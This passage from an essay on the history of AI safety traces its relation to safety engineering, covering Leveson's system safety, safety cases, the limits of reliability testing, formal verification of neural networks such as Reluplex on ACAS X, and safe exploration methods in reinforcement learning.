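The follow-up, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), kept the definition, but it is unclear how far the idea spread. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite Varshney's January paper in their introduction but did not include it among the eleven highly influential papers they started from.

Varshney's definition also creates a problem for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's count. He separated applications with serious consequences for people, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, from low-stakes ones, such as choosing which news story to put at the top of a page. He thought safety mattered much less for the second kind. One paper they cite under noise and outliers is about picking out names in text when the training labels are unreliable. Mistakes in that task are usually harmless, so the paper would hardly count as safety research by Varshney's standard.

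### The system safety tradition

Some engineers complain that AI researchers have not yet learned from safety engineering. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, operators and institutions. One of her lessons is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". For example, a part can work exactly as specified and still contribute to an accident.

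Dobbe's example is a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. That explanation suggests that the fix is better vision software. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. It also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways the company had warned against. A safety engineer in Leveson's tradition would therefore also restrict where the system can operate and prevent drivers from going so long without paying attention.

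In the same tradition, a controller needs four things to keep a process safe, namely goals that include safety constraints, some way to act on the process, feedback about its state, and an accurate model of how it works. Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The authorities used a risk classification system to help decide whom to investigate, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family. Much of this would have remained true with a more accurate classifier.

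If Leveson is right, the comparison between robustness research and reliability engineering does not establish continuity with safety engineering, which she regards as a separate tradition. The largest group of papers in the review could descend entirely from reliability work without continuing safety engineering. Engineers also disagree about what safety is. Varshney defines it partly through probabilities and expected costs. Dobbe, following Leveson, prefers explicit constraints, because an objective function combines many dangerous scenarios into a single number without describing any of them. So anyone who says that AI safety continues safety engineering should say which version they mean.

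Dobbe complains that work called "AI Safety", for which he cites *Concrete Problems*, has largely concerned the internal parts of the AI system. He had also made this criticism with Deborah Raji. After reading research and policy proposals, he concluded that the lessons of system safety "have yet to be absorbed". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also contrasts the field's dominant understanding of safety with Leveson's work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites her repeatedly and has the words "Unlearned Lessons" in its subtitle.

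These complaints would be strange if the field had grown out of system safety. A defender of the engineering view could say that AI safety researchers forgot where their subject came from, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh hint at this when they recommend "reconnecting" with older ideas of safety. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence that AI safety researchers once used these methods. Dobbe offers his chapter as an "on-ramp" for people new to system safety, which suggests he did not think his readers had forgotten it.

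### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection

Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They first argue that if the definition means only that both fields try to prevent harm, the word "engineering" adds nothing. For the word to matter, the definition must mean that research counts as AI safety to the extent that it uses the distinctive methods of safety engineering.

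Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much technical work would qualify as AI safety under this definition. Tests of adversarial robustness, for instance, estimate how reliable a component is. But the definition would exclude Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, attempts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and philosophical work on what alignment requires. It would also exclude proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them. They think a good concept of AI safety should explain why all of this work belongs to one field.

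Their other reason is practical. If funders and governments ranked research by whether it looked like engineering, they would pass over work that could prevent harm. A company could also advertise its commitment to safety while ignoring every problem that engineers do not study. They are especially concerned about harms from autonomous AI agents, which they think have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

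Part of this objection does not apply to Dobbe, whose version of safety engineering includes laws and institutions and could easily include a licensing scheme. The argument about instrumental convergence is harder to fit in, because it concerns what almost any capable agent would have reason to do, whatever system it belonged to.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's distinction between aims and methods also helps with the history. AI safety and safety engineering share an aim, but that doesn't show where AI safety came from. The claim that AI safety took its methods from safety engineering can be checked one method at a time, and it may hold for proving that software meets its specification but not for the off-switch problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also list thirteen works that suggest treating AI safety as continuous with safety engineering. All but two, a 1995 work by Hutchins and the paper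 by Yampolskiy and Fox, date from 2018 or later. The list is not systematic, and it omits Varshney, but it suggests that most people who made the connection did so after AI safety had its name.

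## Software assurance and safety engineering before modern machine learning

Safety engineers developed most of their methods for missiles, reactors and aircraft. By the early 2000s a few of them were trying to apply these methods to neural networks, so we can see which methods carried over and whether anyone in AI safety later used them.

### From a hazard to a safety case

An engineer who wants a learned model to estimate an aircraft's wing angle would start her safety work before the model exists. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the usual sequence. She first lists the hazards of the proposed system, such as the flight computer acting on a badly wrong angle without warning. Then she judges how likely each hazard is to cause an accident and how severe that accident would be. To find hazards that nobody has thought of, she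 can check each signal in the design against a list of guide words, asking, for example, what happens if the angle arrives late or not at all.

She then looks for causes. A fault tree, a method that engineers at Bell Laboratories devised in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, puts the hazard at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. Suppose the model gives a badly wrong angle once in 10,000 flight hours, and a comparison with a separate sensor misses the error one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the hazard occurs at a rate of

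10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

But if ice disables the model's inputs and the separate sensor at the same time once in 100,000 hours, that cause goes under an OR gate, and the total rises to about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the earlier figure. The tree includes this cause only if she thought of it.

Each cause leads to a requirement, for example that the computer must ignore the model's output whenever it differs from the sensor reading by more than two degrees. The engineer then collects evidence, from tests and analysis of the design, that the finished system meets the requirements.

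The safety case combines all of this into one argument. Kurd and Kelly quote a 1996 British defence standard that requires "a well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence" that the software meets its safety requirements. They draw the argument as a diagram with a goal at the top, such as "the network is acceptably safe for this function". The context, shown beside the goal, includes the definition of "acceptably safe" and where the aircraft will fly. A strategy splits the goal into smaller goals, which are split again until test results or a proof can support each one. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then find the step they disagree with.

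A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found it full of errors, because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

### Leveson's system view

Nancy Leveson, a system safety pioneer whose work Dobbe drew on, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this mistake, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She also thinks that fault trees, which are mostly used to find parts that could break, miss too many accidents in which every part works as specified.

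Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore covers the whole system, including managers and regulators, and describes an accident as a failure of control, in which somebody or something did not keep the system within safe limits. The accompanying hazard analysis method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The next steps are to identify how each command could be unsafe and why a controller might give it anyway.

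For example, software might lower an aircraft's nose when the estimated wing angle gets so steep that the wing may lose lift. The loss to prevent is a crash, and the hazards are a wing without lift and a dive the pilot did not intend. An analyst using STPA considers four ways the command "lower the nose" could be unsafe.

| How the command is unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The wing loses lift with the nose still up |
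| The software gives it when it should not | The nose drops during a normal climb |
| The timing or order is wrong | The nose drops only after the wing has lost lift |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The nose keeps dropping after the angle is safe |

For the second row, the analyst asks why the software might act during a normal climb. A bent sensor could report a steep angle. The pilot might not recognise what is happening because nobody told him the software existed, and the manufacturer might have left it out of the manual to save airlines the cost of training. The analyst turns these reasons into constraints on different parts of the system: the software must not act on one sensor alone, the pilot must be able to overrule it, and the regulator must require training. Boeing's 737 MAX had software like this, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019 after the software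 acted on false readings from a single sensor.

An analyst can use STPA without knowing how a controller works inside, so it applies as easily to a neural network as to a pilot. That makes it a plausible ancestor of AI safety. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, a short online history of the field, calls Leveson's work the root of today's safety cases. Kurd and Kelly's paper suggests a different origin. They cite Leveson's 1995 book for what makes software safety-critical, but take their account of safety cases from British defence standards and Kelly's own thesis at York.

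### The limits of testing

Why should an engineer write an argument at all, when she could run the software for long enough to see whether it fails? The usual target for a catastrophic failure in civil aircraft is less than one in 10⁹ flight hours. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

exp(−λT)

To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below λ, the engineer needs a test so long that a program with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing it:

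exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

With λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 340,000 years, without a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), used a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. One copy of a program that just met this target would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before failing.

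Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe. If she starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, her probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify a 50% chance of another thousand without failure, and justifying the same chance for 10⁹ hours takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. Someone who already strongly believes the program is reliable can reach high confidence with less testing, but most of that confidence comes from the initial belief.

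The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because the common bugs appear first, leaving the rare ones in the software. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

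Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together on about three inputs in 10¹². But John Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level that aircraft need. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and joint failures occur once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would believe the system several hundred times safer than it was.

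These results pushed engineers towards proof, because a proof can cover every input, including those that no test would reach. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about proof too. A proof applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They thought no real application was yet simple and well understood enough for proof to give practically complete assurance.

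Aviation authorities accepted a weaker standard. Their software guidance set no numerical error rate, because no method could establish one, and instead specified practices for developers to follow. *Design for Validation* reports that the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had certified the Airbus A320, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. A safety case at least requires the developer to explain why the available evidence should be enough.

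A designer can also avoid needing such extreme reliability. British nuclear guidance told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a reactor also needed separate protection. About 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support that rate at 95 percent confidence, which is a feasible amount of testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers should measure reliability where they can, because those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

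Littlewood and Strigini also warned that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. Machine learning researchers would recognise this as distribution shift. The warning clearly came first, but its motive had nothing to do with intelligent machines. The two later explained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of 10⁻⁹ for safety-critical systems had prompted the paper. They also have a small personal link to the later field through John Rushby, whom they thanked for comments on a draft and whom MIRI cited on safety cases in 2014.

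### Learning controllers and their certification

A program that learns is harder to certify because it may no longer behave in flight as it did when it passed its tests. NASA worked on this problem because it wanted a controller that could relearn how to fly an aircraft after damage, for example by steering with the engines and the remaining control surfaces. Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002) wrote a report for the agency on verifying neural networks for aerospace, and a NASA fact sheet lists developing methods for this kind of verification among the goals of its F-15 research project.

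Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues wrote in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a developer would have to show that the learning settles on a good answer, does so within seconds, and remains stable on the way. The learning can fail to meet any of these requirements. A program that only makes changes that lower its error may stop at a poor solution because every small change from there makes things worse. When the aircraft is flying well, the controls hardly move, so most of the variation in the data is sensor noise, and the program can start to learn from the noise. Jacklin and colleagues advised engineers to use a simpler controller wherever one would do.

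The F-15 team used a proof and a set of safety monitors. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the design in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and a neural network added corrections. The proof used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that grows with the aircraft's tracking error and with the size of the network's weights (its adjustable parameters). If this quantity always falls when it gets too large, neither the error nor the weights can grow without limit. But Jacklin and colleagues pointed out that the theory does not give the size of that limit, and a pilot needs to know whether the limit is one degree or forty.

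The proof also assumed that the single computer running the network worked. The team therefore added monitors that would switch the network off. In one test they inserted a false command to pitch up sharply. The first monitor acted at 6 g, six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A redesigned monitor limited the aircraft to about 2.3 g.

Other engineers used the fact that a network's output usually changes smoothly as its inputs change. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, studied models for civil aircraft that could serve as virtual sensors, much like the wing-angle model. One way to check such a model is to calculate how steeply its output can change and then test it on a grid of inputs. If the output can change by at most two degrees per unit of input, and every possible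 input lies within 0.05 units of a tested one, then no output can differ from the nearest tested output by more than 0.1 degrees. Engineers can't reason this way about ordinary software, because changing one bit of the input can make it execute different code. However, the number of grid points grows very fast with the number of inputs.

Kurd and Kelly wanted criteria for networks in general. They observed that industry mostly kept networks in advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing argument that the networks were safe. Their safety case for a network has four supporting goals. The network must represent the intended function correctly, behave predictably and not forget what it has learned, tolerate faulty inputs, and produce no hazardous output. They count any input outside the specified set as a fault, so the third goal is close to what machine learning researchers call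 robustness. They wanted to know what the network's parts were doing, not just its average accuracy on test data, and were willing to restrict its learning to find out. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005), they applied a network built under such restrictions to jet engines.

This work was meant to prevent aircraft crashes and engine failures, and none of it mentions superintelligence as a motivation.

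### Proofs about networks

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella presented a method for automatically proving that a neural network's output stays within given bounds for every permitted input. The method replaces the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all of the original's, so if the simpler network stays within the bounds, the original does too.

A small example shows how this works and where it can fail. Let x lie between 0 and 2, and let a network compute

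f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. A checker that uses only these ranges concludes that f lies between −1 and 2. It cannot prove that f stays above −0.5, although f never falls below 0. The apparent violation is a false alarm, so the checker refines its approximation, for instance by splitting the inputs at x = 1. Below 1, the second term is 0 and f is at least 0. Above 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so f is again at least 0 and the proof succeeds.

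Pulina and Tacchella tested their method on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. The network had three hidden units, the small functions between input and output, and had learned from 141 examples. They also added false alarms to the training data, which kept the network's outputs closer to the safe range.

*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post by a writer with a background in parallel computing, raises sensible doubts. Ordinary geometry could have given the arm's position without a network, and an extra line of code could have kept the output within bounds. That line would limit the output but not always the machine's behavior, as the F-15's first monitor showed. A more serious difficulty is that a network that labels photographs has no obvious safe range, so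 it is unclear what to prove about its response to a picture of a pedestrian.

The references in Pulina and Tacchella's paper include a later article by Kurd and Kelly with a colleague, a NASA paper on neural controllers, and Diana Gordon's work on keeping learning agents within bounds. None of them is about superintelligence. Yampolskiy and MIRI also cited Gordon, so by 2014 the two groups had at least one source in common, though this doesn't show that either group learned from the other.

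### ACAS X and Reluplex

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them whether to climb or descend. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for a very large number of situations and stored the results in a lookup table. Madhukar (2022), in slides on *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, gives the table's size as two gigabytes.

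In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues published a formal verification of part of the behaviour of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They modelled the two aircraft as moving continuously while the system gave advice at intervals, and proved for which positions and speeds a given piece of advice would prevent a mid-air collision. The proof assumed, among other things, that the pilot followed the advice within certain limits. They then compared these conditions with the system's actual table of advice and found cases where the advice did not meet them.

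Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) knew and respected this work but did not build their agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on it. They remark that accidents arise "in almost any engineering discipline" and single out the verification of the collision avoidance system for praise. They describe it as covering the entire system, which is more than Jeannin and his colleagues had claimed. But they treat such work as that of a neighbouring community and say that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

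A year later Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford combined the two subjects. The version of ACAS X for drones had to fit on small computers, so its developers had trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. The Stanford group's program, Reluplex, checked whether these networks satisfied rules such as not reporting that the sky was clear when another aircraft was close ahead and approaching.

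Each network had 300 hidden units, each of which outputs either 0 or its input. A naive checker would have to consider both cases for every unit, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it cannot make progress otherwise. It proved several rules and found an input for which a network broke one. It handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. However, the group proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

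Later researchers returned to Pulina and Tacchella's idea of checking a simpler network first. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020), the paper that Madhukar's slides present, added the idea to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and greatly improved Marabou's performance. By 2025 the annual competition for verification programs had included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. These tests usually check whether any very small change to one particular picture can alter its label. This is a narrower question than the one about ACAS X, and a proof for one picture does not cover any other.

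Such proofs are hard to extend to the large language models of 2026, partly because of the models' size and partly because the rules to be proved are hard to specify. The Stanford group could write its rules as inequalities because distance, speed and heading were inputs to the network. A language model takes in text, and nobody has written a set of inequalities that defines which texts amount to dangerous advice.

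## Control theory and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

Well before 2016, researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning worked on safe exploration, which means avoiding accidents while a machine is still learning. A proof about a finished network does not protect the machine during this stage. Some safe exploration methods only limit how often accidents happen on average, while others rule accidents out under stated assumptions but require more knowledge in advance.

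### Limits on average cost

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe an agent's environment as a Markov decision process. It specifies the states, actions and rewards, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit *d*. The agent must now

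maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, and operations researchers had published on such problems by the 1980s. A typical application was a communication network, whose operator wants short delays without losing too much traffic. The cost can be anything the designer wants to limit, including crashes.

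Consider a delivery drone with a choice of two routes. The risky route earns 10 per delivery and ends in a crash 5 percent of the time. The safe route earns 6 and never ends in a crash. The company will accept crashes on at most 1 percent of deliveries. If the drone takes the risky route with probability *p*, the limit requires

0.05p ≤ 0.01, so p ≤ 0.2

The expected reward is 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 4*p*, which grows with *p*. The best policy therefore takes the risky route 20 percent of the time and earns 6.8. The company should expect about ten crashes over 1,000 deliveries.

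It is normal for the best policy to be partly random when there is a limit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that each limit adds at most one action to the number a non-random policy would use, so with one limit, the drone never has to choose between more than two routes.

The company could get the same answer by subtracting a penalty from the drone's reward for each crash. With a penalty of 80, the risky route is worth 10 − 0.05 × 80 = 6, the same as the safe one. The drone should always take the risky route if the penalty is smaller, and never if it is larger. Many learning algorithms search for the right penalty, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below it.

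*Markov Decision Processes with sample path constraints* (1989) studies a stricter limit, which the long-run average cost must meet with probability one. A company does not meet this limit if it draws lots once, with a 20 percent chance of using the risky route forever. Its expected crash rate is 1 percent, but its actual rate will be either 0 or 5 percent. A company that draws lots before every delivery meets the limit, but still loses about one drone per hundred deliveries.

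This may be acceptable to a company with a large fleet, but it is little use to someone with a single Mars rover. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) write that one drawback of such limits is that they fail to prevent fatal outcomes in the short term. They also point out that an agent with no outside knowledge must visit a dangerous state before it can label it as dangerous. Such an agent could learn the drone's 5 percent crash rate only by crashing. Stronger guarantees therefore start from something a person already knows.

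### Conditions that a plan must not break

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni wanted software agents to respect certain conditions whatever their users ordered. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human. In one example, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a program told to bring disk use below 90 percent deletes irreplaceable files.

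They worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal. Their "dont-disturb" condition tells the planner not to make something false that was true at the start. For example, the condition might be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Formally, let W₀ be the starting state and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each action. A plan satisfies the condition C if, for every object,

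whenever C is true of the object in W₀, it is also true of it in W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ

The agent does not have to repair anything that was already wrong. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies all of these conditions, so no set of them can contradict itself.

Before adding an action to the plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each condition. It can respond to a conflict in four ways. Suppose it wants to delete a file that has no copy on tape. The planner can go ahead if the effect was already true at the start, but here the file exists. If the action causes the harm only in some circumstances, the planner can make sure those circumstances do not arise, but deletion always removes the file. It can also make the effect harmless, here by copying the file to tape first. If none of these works, it must drop the action and look for another way to free up space.

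A "restore" condition is weaker than a "dont-disturb" condition because the agent may break it along the way, as long as it makes it true again by the end. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. Dont-disturb conditions override the user's orders, which in turn override restore conditions. If deleting valuable files is the only way to free up space, the agent should refuse. But if the only way to carry out an order leaves one file uncompressed, the agent should carry it out.

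These guarantees hold only if the planner has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni called relaxing the first two assumptions the most important open question. A learning agent also cannot rely on the third, because it acts partly to find out what its actions do.

### Lyapunov functions

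In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) obtained guarantees for a learning agent by using a Lyapunov function, a standard tool of control theory, to decide which actions to offer it. The F-15 team used the same tool to show that errors in flight could not grow without limit.

Let *T* be the set of states the system should reach, and let L be a function that is positive outside *T*. Suppose every action available outside *T* either takes the system into *T* or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ. Then the system reaches *T* from any starting state *s* within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. For example, if L starts at 7 and each step lowers it by at least 2, the system arrives within four steps. If it were still outside *T* after four steps, L would be −1 or less, which is impossible because L is positive there.

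The proof holds however the agent chooses its actions, whether it is learning, following an old policy or acting at random, because every action available to it is acceptable. A designer can therefore combine the guarantee with almost any learning algorithm.

Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum that hangs down and has to balance upright. Its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it must swing back and forth to gain energy. With θ as the angle from upright and ω as the speed of rotation, its energy is

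1 + cos θ + ½ω²

The pendulum's energy is 0 when it hangs still and 2 when it stands upright and still. At an energy of 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum will coast towards the top. L is therefore 2 minus the current energy. Pushing in the direction of motion adds energy, so Perkins and Barto gave the agent two controllers that did this, one at full strength and one at half strength. The agent had to learn when to use each.

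The safe agent succeeded in every trial, and its slowest attempt took about 35 seconds. Another agent, with much less built-in knowledge, succeeded in only about half of its first ten tests, although each test lasted up to 900 seconds. But by the end of training the second agent was faster, averaging 18.7 seconds against the safe agent's 21.0. Braking against the swing to turn the pendulum around early is sometimes quicker, but the safe agent could not do this because braking briefly loses energy.

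The method also depends on finding a suitable Lyapunov function, which can be hard, and on the real machine behaving like the mathematical model. It mainly suits tasks such as bringing a system to a desired state, keeping it there or making it follow a path. When Perkins and Barto added random disturbances to the pendulum, no controller could keep it upright forever, and they could guarantee only that it would keep returning to that position.

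### Reachability and the worst disturbance

Reachability analysis finds the set of states from which a controller can still keep a system safe. For example, a drone flying towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the drone has not crashed yet, but it is already outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. If the wind can reduce the braking to 4 metres per second every second, the drone needs 50 metres, so the safe set shrinks.

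For most systems there is no simple formula, and a computer has to work backwards from failure. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state *s* to the nearest failure, with a negative value once the system has failed. The computer starts with V₀ = ℓ and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and [max over u, min over w, of Vₖ(s′)]

where *u* is the controller's action, *w* is the disturbance and s′ is the state that results from both. If Vₖ(s) is at least 0, the controller can avoid failure for *k* steps, however the wind blows within its assumed limits. Once further repetition no longer changes V, the states where it is at least 0 form the safe set. The Hamilton-Jacobi method does the same in continuous time.

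In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac and Akametalu (2017) used this set to supervise a learner. The learner could take any action inside the set, but a safe controller took over at the edge or when new observations cast doubt on the model behind the guarantee. Under this supervision, a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes the same experiment and another in which the quadrotor retreated from a strong disturbance.

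The safety calculation treated the quadrotor as a point mass. Such simplifications are often necessary because the computation grows very fast as variables are added. With 100 values for each variable, position and speed in one direction give 10⁴ states, while in three directions they give 10¹². Unlike a limit on average cost, the method can protect a machine from its first flight, but only if its designers already know roughly how it moves and how strong the wind can get.

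H-infinity control, which control theorists developed in the 1980s, does not need a limit on the wind. It treats control as a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbance but pays for its strength. Let *x* be the drone's distance from its intended path. The controller makes a correction *u*, and a gust *w* then leaves the drone at x + u + w. The controller tries to minimise, and the opponent to maximise,

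(x + u + w)² + u² − 2w²

The first term is the remaining error, the second is the control effort and the third is the price of the gust. For a given *u*, the worst gust is w = x + u. Substituting this leaves 2(x + u)² + u², which is smallest when u = −⅔x. A controller designed for still air would minimise (x + u)² + u² and choose u = −½x, so preparing for the worst gust leads to a stronger correction. It also gives a guarantee. For any gust at all,

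error² + effort² ≤ 2w² + ⅔x²

A small gust can therefore do only limited harm. If the penalty on gusts were below 1 instead of 2, the opponent could make the total arbitrarily large, and no controller could give the corresponding guarantee. The full method applies this game to a whole flight to find the lowest penalty at which the controller can still succeed. Even with this method, a strong enough gust can push the drone into a wall.

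Around 2000, Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning by having a second agent learn the disturbances. García and Fernández connect the wider robust control literature with methods that choose the policy with the best worst case. They reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy earns 311 on average and another earns 310, apart from a later reward that is the same for both. The first can earn as little as 44, while the second never earns less than 310, so most people would give up one point on average to avoid the risk.

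Optimizing for the worst case can also make an agent useless. García and Fernández describe a grid world in which every step has a 21 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. Every policy has the same worst case, so the worst-case criterion cannot distinguish a route beside a dangerous square from one far from it.

### A way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wanted learning agents to be careful in the way that novice pilots of model helicopters are, who often hover low enough to cut the engine and land safely at any moment. Most exploration algorithms relied on the assumption of ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The assumption fails for a helicopter because it may not be able to fly again after a crash.

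Moldovan and Abbeel required the agent to be able to return home. Someone recalls the agent at an unpredictable time, and it switches from its exploration policy to a return policy. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy gets the agent home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. The agent picks the δ-safe policy that it expects to learn the most from.

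Some earlier work based on reachability had taken the easier approach of marking certain states as forbidden. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does afterwards. The existence of a way back also does not guarantee safety. If the route home is on the left on one possible map and on the right on another, and the wrong choice is fatal, the agent is in danger because it does not know which map is correct.

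A planner that averages over its uncertainty can overestimate its chance of success by treating repeated attempts as independent. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be firm enough to climb or too loose. The average model gives each attempt a 50 percent chance of success, so it predicts a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But if the slope is loose, all ten attempts will fail, so the real chance of success is 50 percent.

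Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the uncertain model with the average model and subtracts a penalty for actions whose results are uncertain, which gives a lower bound on the chance of getting home. It then finds the best return policy and uses that policy's value in a constrained Markov decision process, which it solves efficiently with methods from Altman's book. The agent may therefore reject some safe policies, but it will not accept an unsafe one if its beliefs about its surroundings are sound.

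They tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover, using real height measurements from an area of two square kilometres. The rover could drive down steep slopes but could climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
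|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. The safety requirement improved exploration because a stuck rover learns very little, although safety usually reduces performance, as it eventually did with the pendulum. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did as badly as the one with no requirement, even though it also had to meet the 98 percent level. These results come from simulations of one small area, and no space agency would accept a 30 percent chance of losing its rover to get a better map.

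An agent must avoid damaging itself as well as be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes another simulated rover that had to meet both requirements and explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. A version that checked for safety but not for a way back soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.

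### Who worked on it, and why

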